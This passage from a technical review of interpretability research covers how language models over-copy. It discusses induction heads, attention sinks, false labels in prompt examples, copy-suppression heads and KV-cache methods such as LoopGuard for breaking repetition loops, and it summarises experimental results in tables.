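| | GPT-2 study | Doan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, 144 heads | Llama 3.1 8B, 1,024 heads |
| Heads removed | 6 (4%), with the peak at about 4 (3%) | 31 (3%) |
| Heads off from | the start of the output | the start of the repetition |
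| Texts | continuations of various prompts | 100 texts that had already looped |
| What counts as repetition | repeated tokens in short windows | the same ten tokens three times at equal intervals |
| Result | more repetition | fewer loops |

The two measures could disagree about the same text. In Pythia-1.4B, the average loop was about 25 tokens long. A 20-token window is too short to contain a full cycle of that length, so even a perfect loop could have a low local repetition rate. A phrase such as "the city is the largest city in the city" would have a high rate without being a loop. Both studies would be right if removing induction heads broke long loops but left the model repeating single words, which might be the case.

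This is plausible because an induction head promotes the word that followed the current word earlier in the text, which competes with repeating the current word immediately. The GPT-2 study also found that removing several heads together slightly raised overall entropy. In a verbatim loop, the model becomes nearly certain of each token, so entropy should fall. The extra repetition in GPT-2 was therefore probably not mainly verbatim looping.

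The timing of the ablation and the choice of texts could matter just as much. The GPT-2 study started from ordinary prompts, so it could detect repetition caused by the ablation itself, which the Llama test could not. It also ablated the heads throughout generation, while the Llama test ablated them only after repetition began.

Model size is a weaker explanation. The effect shrank from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, but these are only two models from one family. GPT-2 medium also has 384 heads, so if the study removed six from each model, it removed a much smaller share of the heads in GPT-2 medium.

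The remaining possibility is damage from the ablation method. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes an internal feature in Gemma-2-2B that becomes active when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. The experiment removed heads from the same layer one at a time. Setting one head's output to zero cut the feature's activity by 57%, but setting it to its average raised the activity by 7%. That head never output exactly zero in training, so the 57% drop probably reflects disruption more than the head's normal role. The experiment covered only one feature in one layer and used artificial sequences.

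If the GPT-2 study used zero ablation, some of the rise in repetition could have the same cause. But Doan and colleagues also set attention weights to zero, and they found fewer loops. Removing random heads from GPT-2 didn't raise repetition, so the damage would have to be specific to the heads on the list or to their layers.

### Brakes attached to the copying heads

Some parts of GPT-2 small limit repetition, and removing induction heads could disable those parts. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes a neuron in the last layer that makes the model less certain when text repeats. When the model was given 100 tokens twice and the neuron was held at its average activity from the first copy, entropy in the second copy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron normally keeps the model from becoming overconfident.

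The three heads with the highest prefix-matching scores help activate this neuron. When the researchers made those heads attend only to the first token of the text, the neuron's activity fell almost to its level in the first copy. Removing induction heads therefore removes both a source of confident copying and a brake on it. This brake probably can't explain the GPT-2 result under greedy decoding, because the neuron changes the model's confidence but has little effect on which token ranks first. It could contribute under sampling.

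Selecting heads by attention alone can also pick out heads that directly suppress repetition. As *All's Fair in Love and Love* explains, anti-induction heads attend to the same token as induction heads but lower its score. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes 76.9% of the effect of a related head, L10H7, on ordinary web text to copy suppression. Some heads in Pythia may oppose prompted loops in the same way. L10H7 isn't among the top three heads in the confidence study, but if it or a similar head was among the six, removing it would have raised repetition directly.

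The model can also compensate for a missing head, which researchers call self-repair. When McDougall and colleagues removed three heads that copy names, two suppressing heads had less to suppress, and this accounted for 39% of the compensation. The model also rescales the residual stream, so removing one contribution can make the others count for more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* attributes possibly 30% of the repair to a component's direct effects to this rescaling. Compensation would explain why removing copying heads reduces repetition less than expected. It doesn't easily explain repetition rising above the intact model's level, unless the rescaling strengthens heads that promote immediate repeats.

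### An experiment that could separate the reasons

The best test would run the same experiment on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Llama 3.1, using the same decoding method throughout and a fresh sample of prompts, including many that don't lead to loops. Half the runs would remove the induction heads from the first generated token onward, and the other half only from the point where the intact model began to repeat. Each run would have a control that removed other heads from the same layers. The test would measure the local repetition rate of every output and check it for verbatim loops.

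The researchers would also compare three ways of removing a head, which are setting its output to zero, replacing its output with its average, and making the head attend only to the first token. Bajaj and colleagues used the first two in larger models. They drew their random controls from outside the top 300 heads, so the researchers would need a different rule for GPT-2 small, which has only 144 heads.

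If the local rate rose and verbatim loops fell in the same texts, the choice of measure would explain the disagreement. If loops rose when the heads were removed early and fell when they were removed late, timing would explain it. If a rise appeared only when the heads' output was set to zero, that would suggest the intervention had damaged the model. If the models still differed under identical conditions, that would suggest the disagreement came from their size or training.

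Until someone runs such a test, the GPT-2 result is good evidence that less copying doesn't always mean less repetition. It is weak evidence that induction heads prevent verbatim loops, because the study didn't measure such loops separately. The two findings are compatible if induction heads sustain long loops but also steer the model away from cruder repetition.

### How the first token becomes a sink

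The other result depends on where attention heads attend when nothing in the text is relevant to them. A head's attention weights must still sum to one, and much of the weight then goes to the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) defines an attention sink as heavy attention to the first token, even when that token's meaning is unimportant. A head can put its weight there without adding much to the output.

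Yona and colleagues traced how Llama 2 7B creates its attention sink. Heads in the first layer mostly attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has no earlier tokens, so it can attend only to itself, which gives it a distinctive output. In the next layer, two neurons respond to this output by adding very large values to the token's residual stream, and heads in later layers attend strongly to that token. Setting these sink neurons to zero removed most of the large values.

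The mark depends on an average. If $a_{ij}$ is a head's attention from position $i$ to position $j$, and $v_j$ is the information the head reads at $j$, then its output is based on

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

For the first token, this sum is just $v_1$. In ordinary text, later tokens get a mixture of different vectors. But if every token so far is "poem", all the vectors are the same, so their weighted average is $v_1$ whatever the weights, and every "poem" looks like a first token.

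A real prompt has other words before the run, such as an instruction to repeat, and these also contribute to the attention average. Their share shrinks as the run grows. If a head spreads its attention evenly, a ten-token instruction receives 9% of it after 100 copies and 1% after 1,000. Yona and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of tokens before the run, the final vector for the last copy approaches the word's vector when it stands alone. For a one-layer model, the difference shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by $n$, the number of copies. Barbero and colleagues had proved that $n$ copies come to look like $n+1$, and this theorem adds that a long run comes to look like a single word at the start of a text.

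Triggering the sink neurons took 450 copies in Llama 1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B Instruct and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Some words, including "dust", never triggered them in Llama 2. The first layer's method of marking was specific to Llama 2, though the other models also had sink neurons.

Newer experiments support the role of the unmixed average. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, forced the sixteenth token of ordinary text to attend only to itself. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share of heads in which it acted as a sink rose from 0.1% to 74%. They also gave models 64 copies of one token with nothing before them, and in Llama 3.2 3B very large values appeared at every position. When they inserted a different token early in the run, the values subsided after it. The repeated-token results were consistent in three of the five models but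 weaker in Mistral 7B and Pythia-1B, where they depended on the tokens used.

### Why the model stops repeating

According to Yona and colleagues, a long run of one repeated token creates many false sinks, which draw far too much attention and make the model stray from its task. In one of their examples, Llama 1 stopped repeating "poem" and began a passage about the United States in the nineteenth century.

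Another example is less convincing as evidence for the sink circuit. Given the word "as" 50 times, Pythia-12B wrote a description of 3D printing that closely resembled a web page in its training data. The other models needed far more repetitions, and the paper doesn't identify sink neurons in Pythia. The example shows that repeated words can disrupt a model's output, but another mechanism may have been responsible.

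The patch tests the explanation more directly. While the model reads the prompt, the patch records a sink neuron's activity at the second token, where it should be at its normal low level. It then holds the neuron at that level for all later tokens, including the ones the model writes, so only the real first token can still activate it. The paper's examples show that this counteracts the drift, but the paper does not report how often the patch works.

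The patch had little effect on scores on five standard tests. Llama 2's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 41.2 to 42.2. The largest loss was 1.8 points, for Llama 1 on a test of truthfulness. Mistral lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points on every test, which Yona and colleagues also consider negligible. They didn't compare performance with and without examples in the prompt, so the effect on in-context learning is unknown. But the patch doesn't change the attention heads, so a large loss is less likely than when researchers remove induction heads.

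A successful patch makes the model repeat more, because the model can then continue with the word it was supposed to repeat. The patch therefore fixes failed copying, not loops. A model can also show both this failure and the overshoot seen in Qwen, since it might write far more than 512 copies and still break off after several thousand.

Stronger copying doesn't always mean more looping, because the feedback can reverse. Wang and colleagues describe induction heads as increasingly dominant while a word repeats, but a long enough run can end the repetition even with every head intact. One possible reason is that a copying head still attends strongly to the earlier words but retrieves little from them. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that the vectors heads read from a sink token vary much less than those of its neighbours, and that every position behaves like a sink when the input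 is one repeated token. Yona and colleagues didn't measure induction heads, so this link remains untested.

The reversal probably doesn't extend to most natural loops. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) classes the work of Yona and colleagues as research on repetitive input rather than on loops in a model's output. A repeated sentence contains many different tokens, so the first layer's averages stay mixed and the sentence's words shouldn't become false sinks. For example, Llama 1 stopped repeating "poem" but, after a few sentences about the nineteenth century, began to repeat two of them, about social change and a growing population, again and again.

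## Copying the wrong thing from the prompt

A model can copy too much without looping. It may repeat mistakes from the examples in its prompt when it answers a new question, or copy an answer from a correct example instead of working out its own. These answers are often a single word, which is too short for self-reinforcement to build up, so one might expect weakening the copying heads to do less harm here than it does in loops.

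### Wrong labels in the examples

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models classification problems in which every example had a wrong label. The errors were consistent, so every sport in a prompt might be labeled "animal". In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, 40 such examples lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points compared with 40 correct ones, averaged over 14 datasets. On tasks with more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples had given to that class, so it was following the examples and not just making more random errors.

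To find where false examples start to lower accuracy, the researchers applied the model's final output step to the residual stream after each layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar with correct and false examples until about layer 13 of 28, then fell with false examples. Stopping at layer 16 raised accuracy with false examples from 37.4% to 47.7% and lowered accuracy with correct examples only slightly, from 65.5% to 64.0%. Setting only the late attention heads to zero worked about as well as stopping early, while zeroing the late feed-forward layers hardly helped. But in the larger GPT-NeoX, zeroing the late heads made no real difference.

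Halawi and colleagues then looked for what they call false induction heads, which attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new input and raise the probability of those labels. They scored each head by

$$\sum_{\text{same class}} a(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\text{other classes}} a(x, y_i)$$

where $a(x, y_i)$ is the attention from the new input $x$ to the label $y_i$ of an earlier example, and $L$ is the number of labels. With three labels, a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels of same-class examples and 0.2 on the others scores 0.5. A head that ignores class scores zero if the classes are equally common. They call this a prefix-matching score, but it measures matching by meaning and not the matching of identical tokens that the standard score measures.

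They ranked GPT-J's heads on a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals, then set the top five, about 1% of the total, to zero. Across the 14 other datasets, this cut the accuracy gap between correct and false examples by an average of 38.9%. Accuracy with correct examples fell by 1.3 points. At GPT-J's average scores, that would raise accuracy with false examples from about 37% to about 47%. Removing five random heads barely helped. On the toy task, the top five heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while random sets of five favored neither label much.

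Results varied widely around these averages. With correct examples, the effect of removing the heads ranged from a gain of nearly 6 points in accuracy to a loss of about 9, depending on the dataset. When only half the labels were wrong, removing the heads closed just 15% of the gap. Percentages are also unstable when the gap is small. On one dataset in the half-wrong test, removing random heads widened the gap by 218%. The five heads are probably not the whole mechanism, since *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) identifies two further groups of heads that help process false examples.

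### The same heads when the labels are right

The score for "false induction heads" does not depend on whether a label is true, so despite their name, these heads may not specialise in errors. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes similar heads in Qwen3-4B. About twenty heads in the middle layers write each example's class into the residual stream at its label. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare those classes with the class of the new input and copy the labels of the examples that match. The paper calls them "in effect, induction heads keyed on a class", and they would copy a label whether it was correct or false.

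Removing the five heads from GPT-J may have done so little harm because the model didn't need the labels. It had learned in training what a positive film review looks like, and it did nearly as well when stopped at layer 16. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", the model did no better than chance when stopped early, because only the examples showed what each letter meant. Removing the five heads would probably do much more harm with those labels, as removing induction heads did in Crosbie and Shutova's Foo and Bar tasks.

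Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested the extreme case where all eight examples had the same label. On items whose correct answer was the other label, accuracy was at most 12% in six models of up to 8 billion parameters, compared with 51 to 86% when the examples used both labels. In Pythia-1B, Liu replaced the output of individual heads with their output from a matching prompt that used both labels. Four of the model's 128 heads closed 87.6% of the gap. But zeroing the heads that most strongly promoted the repeated label did not help, and it lowered accuracy on the ordinary prompts.

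Liu attributes this difference to redundancy, with other heads taking over when some are missing. The difference could also arise because the patch supplied the right answer, since the right label appeared among the examples in the prompt that the replacement came from. Inserting the four heads' output would then help even if those heads had not caused the original error.

In another test, Liu labeled the examples with a mix of five nonsense words. Models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on the real answer, "dog". Liu argues that false induction heads can't explain this because there is no single label to copy. This argument rules out a head that copies only one token, but a head could also spread its attention over several labels and promote them all.

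Changing the prompt worked better than removing heads. Adding one correctly labelled example of the missing class raised accuracy from 0 to 100% when the example was placed last, but had no effect when it was placed first.

### Answering with an example's answer

A model may reuse an answer from the examples in its prompt, even when the examples are correct. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024) call this copying bias in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*. They count a wrong answer as a copying error if it appears among the example answers. For example, if the task is to count the vowels in a name and the examples give 2 for New York and 1 for Lyon, a model that answers 2 for Florida has made a copying error, since the right answer is 3.

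This definition also counts ordinary wrong guesses as copying. Most short words have between one and four vowels, so a wrong guess will often match an example by chance. On a task with two labels, every wrong answer counts as copying if the examples show both. One could estimate the chance rate by counting how often wrong answers match the examples from a different prompt.

Ali and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible, using vowel-counting problems that the model had answered with a copying error. They measured

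$$\Delta L = P(\text{correct answer}) - \sum_i P(\text{example answer } i)$$

and estimated how much each neuron contributed to it by raising the neuron from zero to its actual value in 20 steps and adding up the effects. They then pruned between 1 and 10% of the neurons in one layer, choosing the layer and the share that worked best on further vowel-counting problems.

The same pruning helped on tasks that were not used to select the neurons. When the prompt gave one example of changing a letter to upper case, pruning raised OPT-350M's accuracy from 0.24 to 0.51, while pruning random neurons gave 0.23. In GPT-2 small, accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.53, but random pruning also raised it to 0.34, so about a third of the gain did not depend on which neurons were pruned. With two examples, GPT-2 small scored 0.96 with or without pruning. Ali and colleagues report that losses on other tasks were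 rare and small.

The method also improved Mamba, a type of model without attention heads. Copying bias therefore doesn't require induction heads, although they may contribute to it in transformers.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested induction heads directly in *From Copying to Composition*. Their prompts define word endings for four features, for example "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. Each prompt shows three of the four combinations of size and number on made-up words, and the model has to give the fourth for a new word, "wug". The right answer for "big many" is "wug-or-nak". Copying the ending of the closest example, "big one", gives "wug-or-um".

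Researchers replaced the output of the 16 heads in Pythia-2.8B with the highest induction scores on random tokens, substituting output from other prompts at the answer. Given the correct beginning of the word, the model then chose the correct ending 49% of the time, up from 18%. But when it had to write the whole word, its success on new combinations rose only from 5% to 11%, while its success on combinations already shown in the prompt fell from 81% to 56%.

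The model lost 25 points where copying was right and gained 6 where copying was wrong. The gain was small probably partly because the right answer also consists of copied pieces. To write "wug-or-nak", the model has to retrieve "wug", "-or" and "-nak" from different places in the prompt. Weakening the heads makes the wrong ending less likely, but it also makes the right word harder to assemble.

### Copying without a matching context

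Some over-copying doesn't fit the induction rule. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models raise the probability of almost any token that has appeared in the prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment. Putting the random word "Promotion" before an unrelated question can make "Promotion" 10 to 100 times more probable as the answer, though it usually remains improbable. A strict induction head can't explain this, because it copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and "Promotion" didn't follow one. Niu and colleagues found other heads, 3 to 10% of the total, whose removal sharply reduced the effect and, they report, did little damage to other abilities.

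In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call this kind of copying parroting and show that the same head can do both parroting and induction. When they removed the earlier matching text but left the word to be copied in place, the heads still copied it, but less strongly. A head with a high prefix-matching score may therefore also copy words that the induction rule would not pick.

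They then tried to reduce the harm that irrelevant text does to a model's answers. For instance, putting "Computers are useful" before a question about Germany's capital lowers the logit of "Berlin". In each model, they chose about ten heads that attended to the irrelevant text and contributed less to the right answer when that text was present. They excluded heads that retrieve useful facts from the prompt. Blocking the chosen heads from attending to the added text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy on four tasks and kept most of the benefit of helpful text.

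A broader repair, which restored the output of all the attention heads in the middle layers, recovered 41 to 90% of the lost support for the right answer. But it also removed 45 to 87% of the benefit of added text that contained the answer, so choosing heads narrowly mattered more than choosing many. Copying was only part of the problem. "Berlin" lost support mainly because the chosen heads contributed less from the question itself.

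### When the repeated word is the right one

Repeating a word from the prompt can be correct even when it looks redundant. Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, consider someone who will study philosophy in France or Spain, or mathematics in Germany or France. It sounds natural to say that she will go to "France or Spain or Germany or France", because the two mentions of France belong to different plans. In a similar test, 72% of people filled the last blank with the repeated word, compared with 28% when the first sentence merely listed the places. Most of the language models tested also repeated the word in the first case and not in the second, though the smallest did worse.

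To test causally what the model stores at each mention, Boguraev and colleagues took its internal state at one "France" and inserted it at the same word in a sentence where either plan was possible. A state from the first mention made the model more likely to continue with the first subject, and a state from the second mention did the same for the second subject. The word was the same in both cases, so the inserted state must have carried information about the plan.

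The evidence about induction heads is weaker. In Llama 2 7B, nine heads that matter for repeating sentences attended strongly to the second "France" when the plans were separate, but not when the first sentence was a list. The researchers did not remove or patch these heads, so the result doesn't show that the heads cause the model to repeat the word.

The wording could also explain the difference in attention. The first sentence contains "Germany or France", so when the summary reaches "Germany or", a head can find an exact match in that sentence but not in the list. Consistent with this, the heads attended much less to "France" when the first sentence had "France or Germany" instead. They may respond to word order without any information about whether the repetition is redundant. Either way, if the heads do help write the word, weakening them to prevent loops would also make this correct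 repetition less likely.

### Heads that hold copying back

McDougall and colleagues describe how L10H7, the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 small, lowers the probability of a copied word. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Because of that prediction, L10H7 attends to "love" in the prompt and lowers its logit, so "war" becomes the top prediction.

This makes copy suppression more selective than descaling. Descaling shrinks an induction head's output whether or not the copy is right, while L10H7 acts mainly on words that the model is already about to repeat. For about 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to one of them, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. L10H7 can still suppress a correct repetition, but on average it improves the model's predictions.

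The balance between copying and suppression changes during training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", which has appeared only once, but early in training, Pythia models go through a stage where they prefer the repeated name, "John". After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 32% of the time, even though its general predictions were still improving. Nine other training runs of the same size showed the same dip.

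Dahiya and Blondin found heads that made this error worse and replaced their output with an average taken from prompts where no name was repeated. Averaging over many names avoided the problem with Liu's patch, which brought in one particular answer. The researchers then changed only the name that these heads read at its first mention. The heads' contribution moved towards the new name, so they were copying a name rather than raising the logit of "John" for some other reason. This doesn't make them induction heads, since the researchers did not select them by prefix matching.

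At the same stage, the head that would later suppress the repeated name gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John", compared with 85% a thousand steps later. When Dahiya and Blondin copied this head's fully trained weights into the early model, accuracy rose from 32% to 69%.

The two interventions can be compared by how far they move the difference between the logits of the right name and the repeated name.

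| Pythia model | Difference at the low point | Change from replacing the copying heads' output | Change from adding the trained suppressing head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.75 | +0.80 | +1.60 |
| 410M | −0.70 | +0.29 | +2.58 |
| 1B | −0.54 | +0.38 | +1.53 |

Adding suppression helped more than removing copying at every size. The comparison isn't exact, because removing copying involved several heads and separate test prompts, while adding suppression involved one head with weights from a much later stage of training. The result still suggests that a model may over-copy because its suppression is weak rather than because its copying is too strong. Other components also help suppress copying, even in the fully trained models, since replacing the suppressing head's output with its average left accuracy at 78% in the smallest model and 99% in the largest.

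Strengthening suppression might therefore be an alternative to weakening induction heads for stopping loops, but these experiments cover only a choice between two names. A suppressing head that was too strong could also prevent the model from repeating a name or number when it should.

### The price of damping, compared with loops

The measured cost of weakening heads varies widely, and the kind of over-copying explains only part of the variation.

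| Study | Intervention | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | 5 heads removed from GPT-J | Gap between correct and false examples reduced by 39% | 1.3 points of accuracy with correct examples |
| Kukreja and colleagues | About 10 heads per model blocked from reading added text | 57% of lost accuracy recovered | Some of the benefit of helpful text |
| Yang and colleagues | Output of 16 heads replaced in Pythia-2.8B | 6 points more success on new word forms | 25 points less success on forms already shown |
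| Doan and colleagues | 31 heads removed from Llama 3.1 | Far fewer loops | 53 to 77 points of recall on patterned sequences |

The two interventions that reduced performance less used heads chosen for their part in a particular error. The two that reduced it more used heads chosen by how well they copy random tokens, and were tested on tasks whose answers the model could find only in the prompt. GPT-J's classification tasks had familiar answers, so they could hardly reveal the same loss. Removing GPT-J's five heads and then testing it on Foo and Bar would show how much its smaller loss is due to the choice of heads and how much to the choice of test.

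Loops also require weakening the heads for longer, because a loop can run for hundreds of tokens while a false label affects one word. During that time, the model may miscopy any name or number it has to repeat. However, a loop is visible in the output, so a system could weaken the heads only after repetition begins. A false label is harder to detect, so the system would have to weaken the heads on every prompt, including those whose examples are correct.

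## Long outputs and reasoning: heads that lock onto recent text

In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system that intervenes only after a loop has begun. It deletes the repeated text from the memory that the attention heads read, without weakening any of the heads.

That memory is the KV cache. For each token, a head computes a key, which helps determine how strongly later positions attend to the token, and a value, which is the information passed to those positions. The model stores both to avoid recomputing them at every step.

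### Why attention repeats along with the text

Xu, Wu and colleagues found that during loops, some heads concentrate their attention on a narrow stretch at the end of the output. Each repeat adds more recent tokens that resemble the current ones. The variety of the output stays high at first, then drops sharply and doesn't recover. In their tests, this drop happened sooner and more often in smaller models.

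They explain the loop's stability through rotary position embeddings, the method many models use to keep track of word order. To score an earlier token, a head compares its key with a vector from the current position, called the query. The method first rotates both vectors by angles proportional to their positions. For one pair of coordinates, the score from position $t$ to position $i$ is

$$s(t,i) = q_t^{\top} R\big(\omega(t-i)\big)\, k_i$$

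where $q_t$ is the query, $k_i$ is the key, and $R$ is a rotation whose speed is $\omega$. A head adds up many such terms with different speeds. Position enters each term only as the distance $t-i$.

Now suppose that the text repeats every $P$ tokens, and that the queries and keys repeat with it. Moving both positions back by $P$ leaves the distance unchanged, so

$$s(t,i) \approx s(t-P,\; i-P)$$

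In a 25-token loop, the attention score from position 500 to position 480 is almost the same as the score from 475 to 455, one cycle earlier. Small differences between cycles change the score only slightly. For example, if the query and key in one term of the score have length 1 and each changes by 0.01, the term changes by at most 0.0201.

Duan and colleagues provide some evidence that a model's internal vectors repeat in this way. In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, they compared the vectors for the same token in successive cycles. After enough cycles, the cosine similarity was close to 1, its maximum.

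The argument assumes the model is already looping, so it can't explain how the loop began. It also applies to any head that uses rotary embeddings, whatever the head does. Xu, Wu and colleagues sketch a proof that small disturbances die out, but they assume the property that would cause this.

### Caches that keep the most-attended tokens

Xu, Wu and colleagues also say that reusing the KV cache stabilises loops. With a complete cache, this can't be literally true, because the stored keys and values are the same ones the model would get by recomputing them. Reuse saves time without changing the output, so the cache can affect a loop only if a system discards part of it.

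Many systems discard part of the cache because it grows with every token. One method, H2O, keeps the most recent tokens and those that have received the most attention so far. In a loop, the repeated tokens receive the most attention, so H2O keeps them and discards other text that could have led the model to a different continuation.

The worked example in the first section shows how this could change which token the model picks. With three earlier copies in the context, the copies have a weight of 60 against 100 for everything else, and the head adds 3.75 logits, just short of the 4 needed for the copied token to be picked. If the cache drops tokens that account for half of that 100, the copies' share of attention rises from 0.38 to 0.55. The head then adds 5.45 logits, and greedy decoding picks the copied token.

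### Deleting what the heads would copy

LoopGuard's detector examines the last 256 tokens for three signs of a loop:

- Fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct.
- A standard compression program shrinks the text to less than 12% of its size.
- The model has given its first choice a probability above 0.9 for about six tokens in a row.

The detector requires at least two signs and evidence that the repetition is persisting. That evidence can be either that almost nothing new has appeared for several steps or that the end of the text repeats at a short interval. Requiring persistence keeps the detector from reacting to a briefly repeated phrase.

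LoopGuard then rebuilds the cache from the first 32 tokens, an evenly spaced sample of the older text, and a sample of the recent text without the repeated blocks. It then waits at least 32 tokens before acting again. If the loop soon returns, it keeps less of the recent text.

Descaling weakens the chosen heads on every token, while this method still lets them copy anything left in the cache. An induction head can copy a token even if the preceding token has been deleted, because the remaining token's key was computed before the deletion and still encodes the preceding token. But it can't copy a token that has itself been deleted. The test prompts averaged about 3,900 and 5,400 tokens, and the rebuilt cache holds at most 1,024, so rebuilding the cache deletes most of the prompt. If the prompt contained worked examples, many of their labels would be deleted too. Xu, Wu and colleagues did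 not test how much this harms in-context learning.

### Prompts built to cause loops

LoopGuard's developers tested it on LoopBench, a set of prompts they designed to cause loops. In 300 of these prompts, the model has to list the people, places and organisations in a long, repetitive news transcript, using the same three fields for each entry. One model got as far as "U.S. Air Force Academy" and then repeated that entry endlessly. Even a correct list repeats the fields, so the task requires some copying but penalises too much of it.

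The other 200 prompts instruct the model to interpret a story, correct the interpretation, expand it, and repeat. They include one or two completed rounds for the model to continue. Some of the repetition therefore follows the prompt's instructions, as it did when Qwen had to write a word 512 times.

The table shows the share of outputs that looped under greedy decoding. Every method except the full cache had a limit of 1,024 tokens. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and a sliding window of recent ones, regardless of how much attention they receive.

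| Task and model | Full cache | StreamingLLM | H2O | LoopGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists, Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Lists, Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Stories, Qwen3-1.7B | 93.5% | 97.2% | 99.8% | 2.7% |
| Stories, Llama 3.2 1B | 94.7% | 98.4% | 100% | 2.3% |

These rates are weak evidence of how often the models would loop on ordinary prompts. The definition of a loop also favours LoopGuard. An output counts as a loop only if it has low variety, compresses well, and runs to at least 2,480 of the 2,500 tokens allowed. With LoopGuard, the average output ended after about 1,300 to 1,500 tokens, and a text that repeated itself for a while before ending would count as a success. The paper doesn't report whether the lists were correct, and it isn't clear that stopping was the right response to the story prompts.

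The loops also kept coming back. On average, LoopGuard intervened 4.8 times per text, mostly between tokens 800 and 1,300. Deleting the repeated text seems to interrupt a loop without removing whatever starts it.

The timing of pruning mattered a great deal. When the system pruned the cache throughout, without waiting for a loop, 79.8% of the texts still looped despite an average of 12.5 interventions. When a version relied only on the model's confidence, 35.4% still looped. These comparisons support waiting for clear signs of a loop, but they don't establish that the repeated text was the right thing to delete. Testing that would require deleting an equal amount of other text at the same moments.

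LoopGuard also had an F1 score of 53.61 out of 100 on questions that require combining facts from several documents, compared with 50.49 for the full cache, 33.73 for H2O and 21.05 for StreamingLLM. Xu, Wu and colleagues suggest that pruning removed distracting text. But the answers to such questions are usually a few words long, and LoopGuard never intervenes in the first 64 tokens of an output, so it should do nothing and score the same as the full cache. The gain may come from trimming the long prompt to fit the memory limit, in which case it is weak evidence about whether interrupting a loop harms the output.

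### Does attention-based caching make loops worse?

On the story prompts, H2O raised the loop rate by 5 to 6 points over the full cache. StreamingLLM, which doesn't use attention scores to choose what to keep, raised it by 3.7 points, so more than half of the increase could come from losing context of any kind. Still, H2O's outputs were the most repetitive by both measures of variety, for both models and both tasks. This fits the proposed feedback, though the effect is much smaller than LoopGuard's.

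On ordinary reasoning problems, keeping the most-attended tokens works well. *Hold Onto That Thought* (Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of shrinking the cache on eight tests. With a cache of only 128 tokens, a reasoning model based on Llama 8B solved 37% of a set of school maths problems using H2O and 6% using StreamingLLM. It solved 72% using an adapted version of SnapKV, which also selects tokens by attention, about the same as with the full cache. Both results can hold if attention identifies the important tokens well until a loop begins.

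Continually removing redundant text from the cache has mixed effects. *R-KV* (2025) discards tokens that are unimportant or similar to others, and reports performance comparable to a full cache while keeping 10 to 34% of the contents. But *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026) found that this method, at a 25% compression rate, made two reasoning models write 39% and 79% more on competition mathematics problems. The extra text isn't necessarily loops, but a less repetitive cache doesn't always make a model finish sooner.

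### Are the locked heads induction heads?

Xu, Wu and colleagues show attention maps for selected heads in layers 16 and 20 to 22, but they don't give prefix-matching scores or remove any heads to see whether the loops stop. Their results therefore don't establish that induction heads cause the loops.

The maps give some reason for doubt because they contain narrow vertical stripes. In the usual layout, each row is a current position and each column is an earlier one, so a vertical stripe means many successive positions attend to the same token. An induction head moves forward through the earlier copy as the model writes, which would produce diagonal lines. The stripes could come from heads that attend to a few fixed tokens in each copy, such as punctuation. That would fit the attention to low-information tokens that Mahaut and Franzon reported in natural loops. *Resource Consumption Threats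 in Large Language Models* gives line breaks as an example of such tokens.

LoopGuard's success is causal evidence that loops depend on reading earlier text, but it can't identify which heads do the reading either. Deleting a copy removes it for every head, so induction heads, self-finding heads and any neurons that depend on them would all lose their input.

### Digits and sentences in reasoning models

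Reasoning models produce long outputs, which give them more opportunities to loop. To study this, Duan and colleagues built a separate set of 700 problems, also called LoopBench, which includes long calculations and logic puzzles. They distinguish numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat whole sentences.

The two kinds respond differently to temperature, a setting that divides the logits before the softmax. A higher temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. The figures below show the percentage of problems on which each model looped.

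| Model | Kind of loop | Temperature 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Statement | 61.4 | 44.9 | 3.9 |
| | Numerical | 30.6 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Statement | 7.6 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| | Numerical | 33.4 | 26.4 | 18.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Statement | 33.4 | 13.4 | 9.0 |
| | Numerical | 19.7 | 27.8 | 38.9 |

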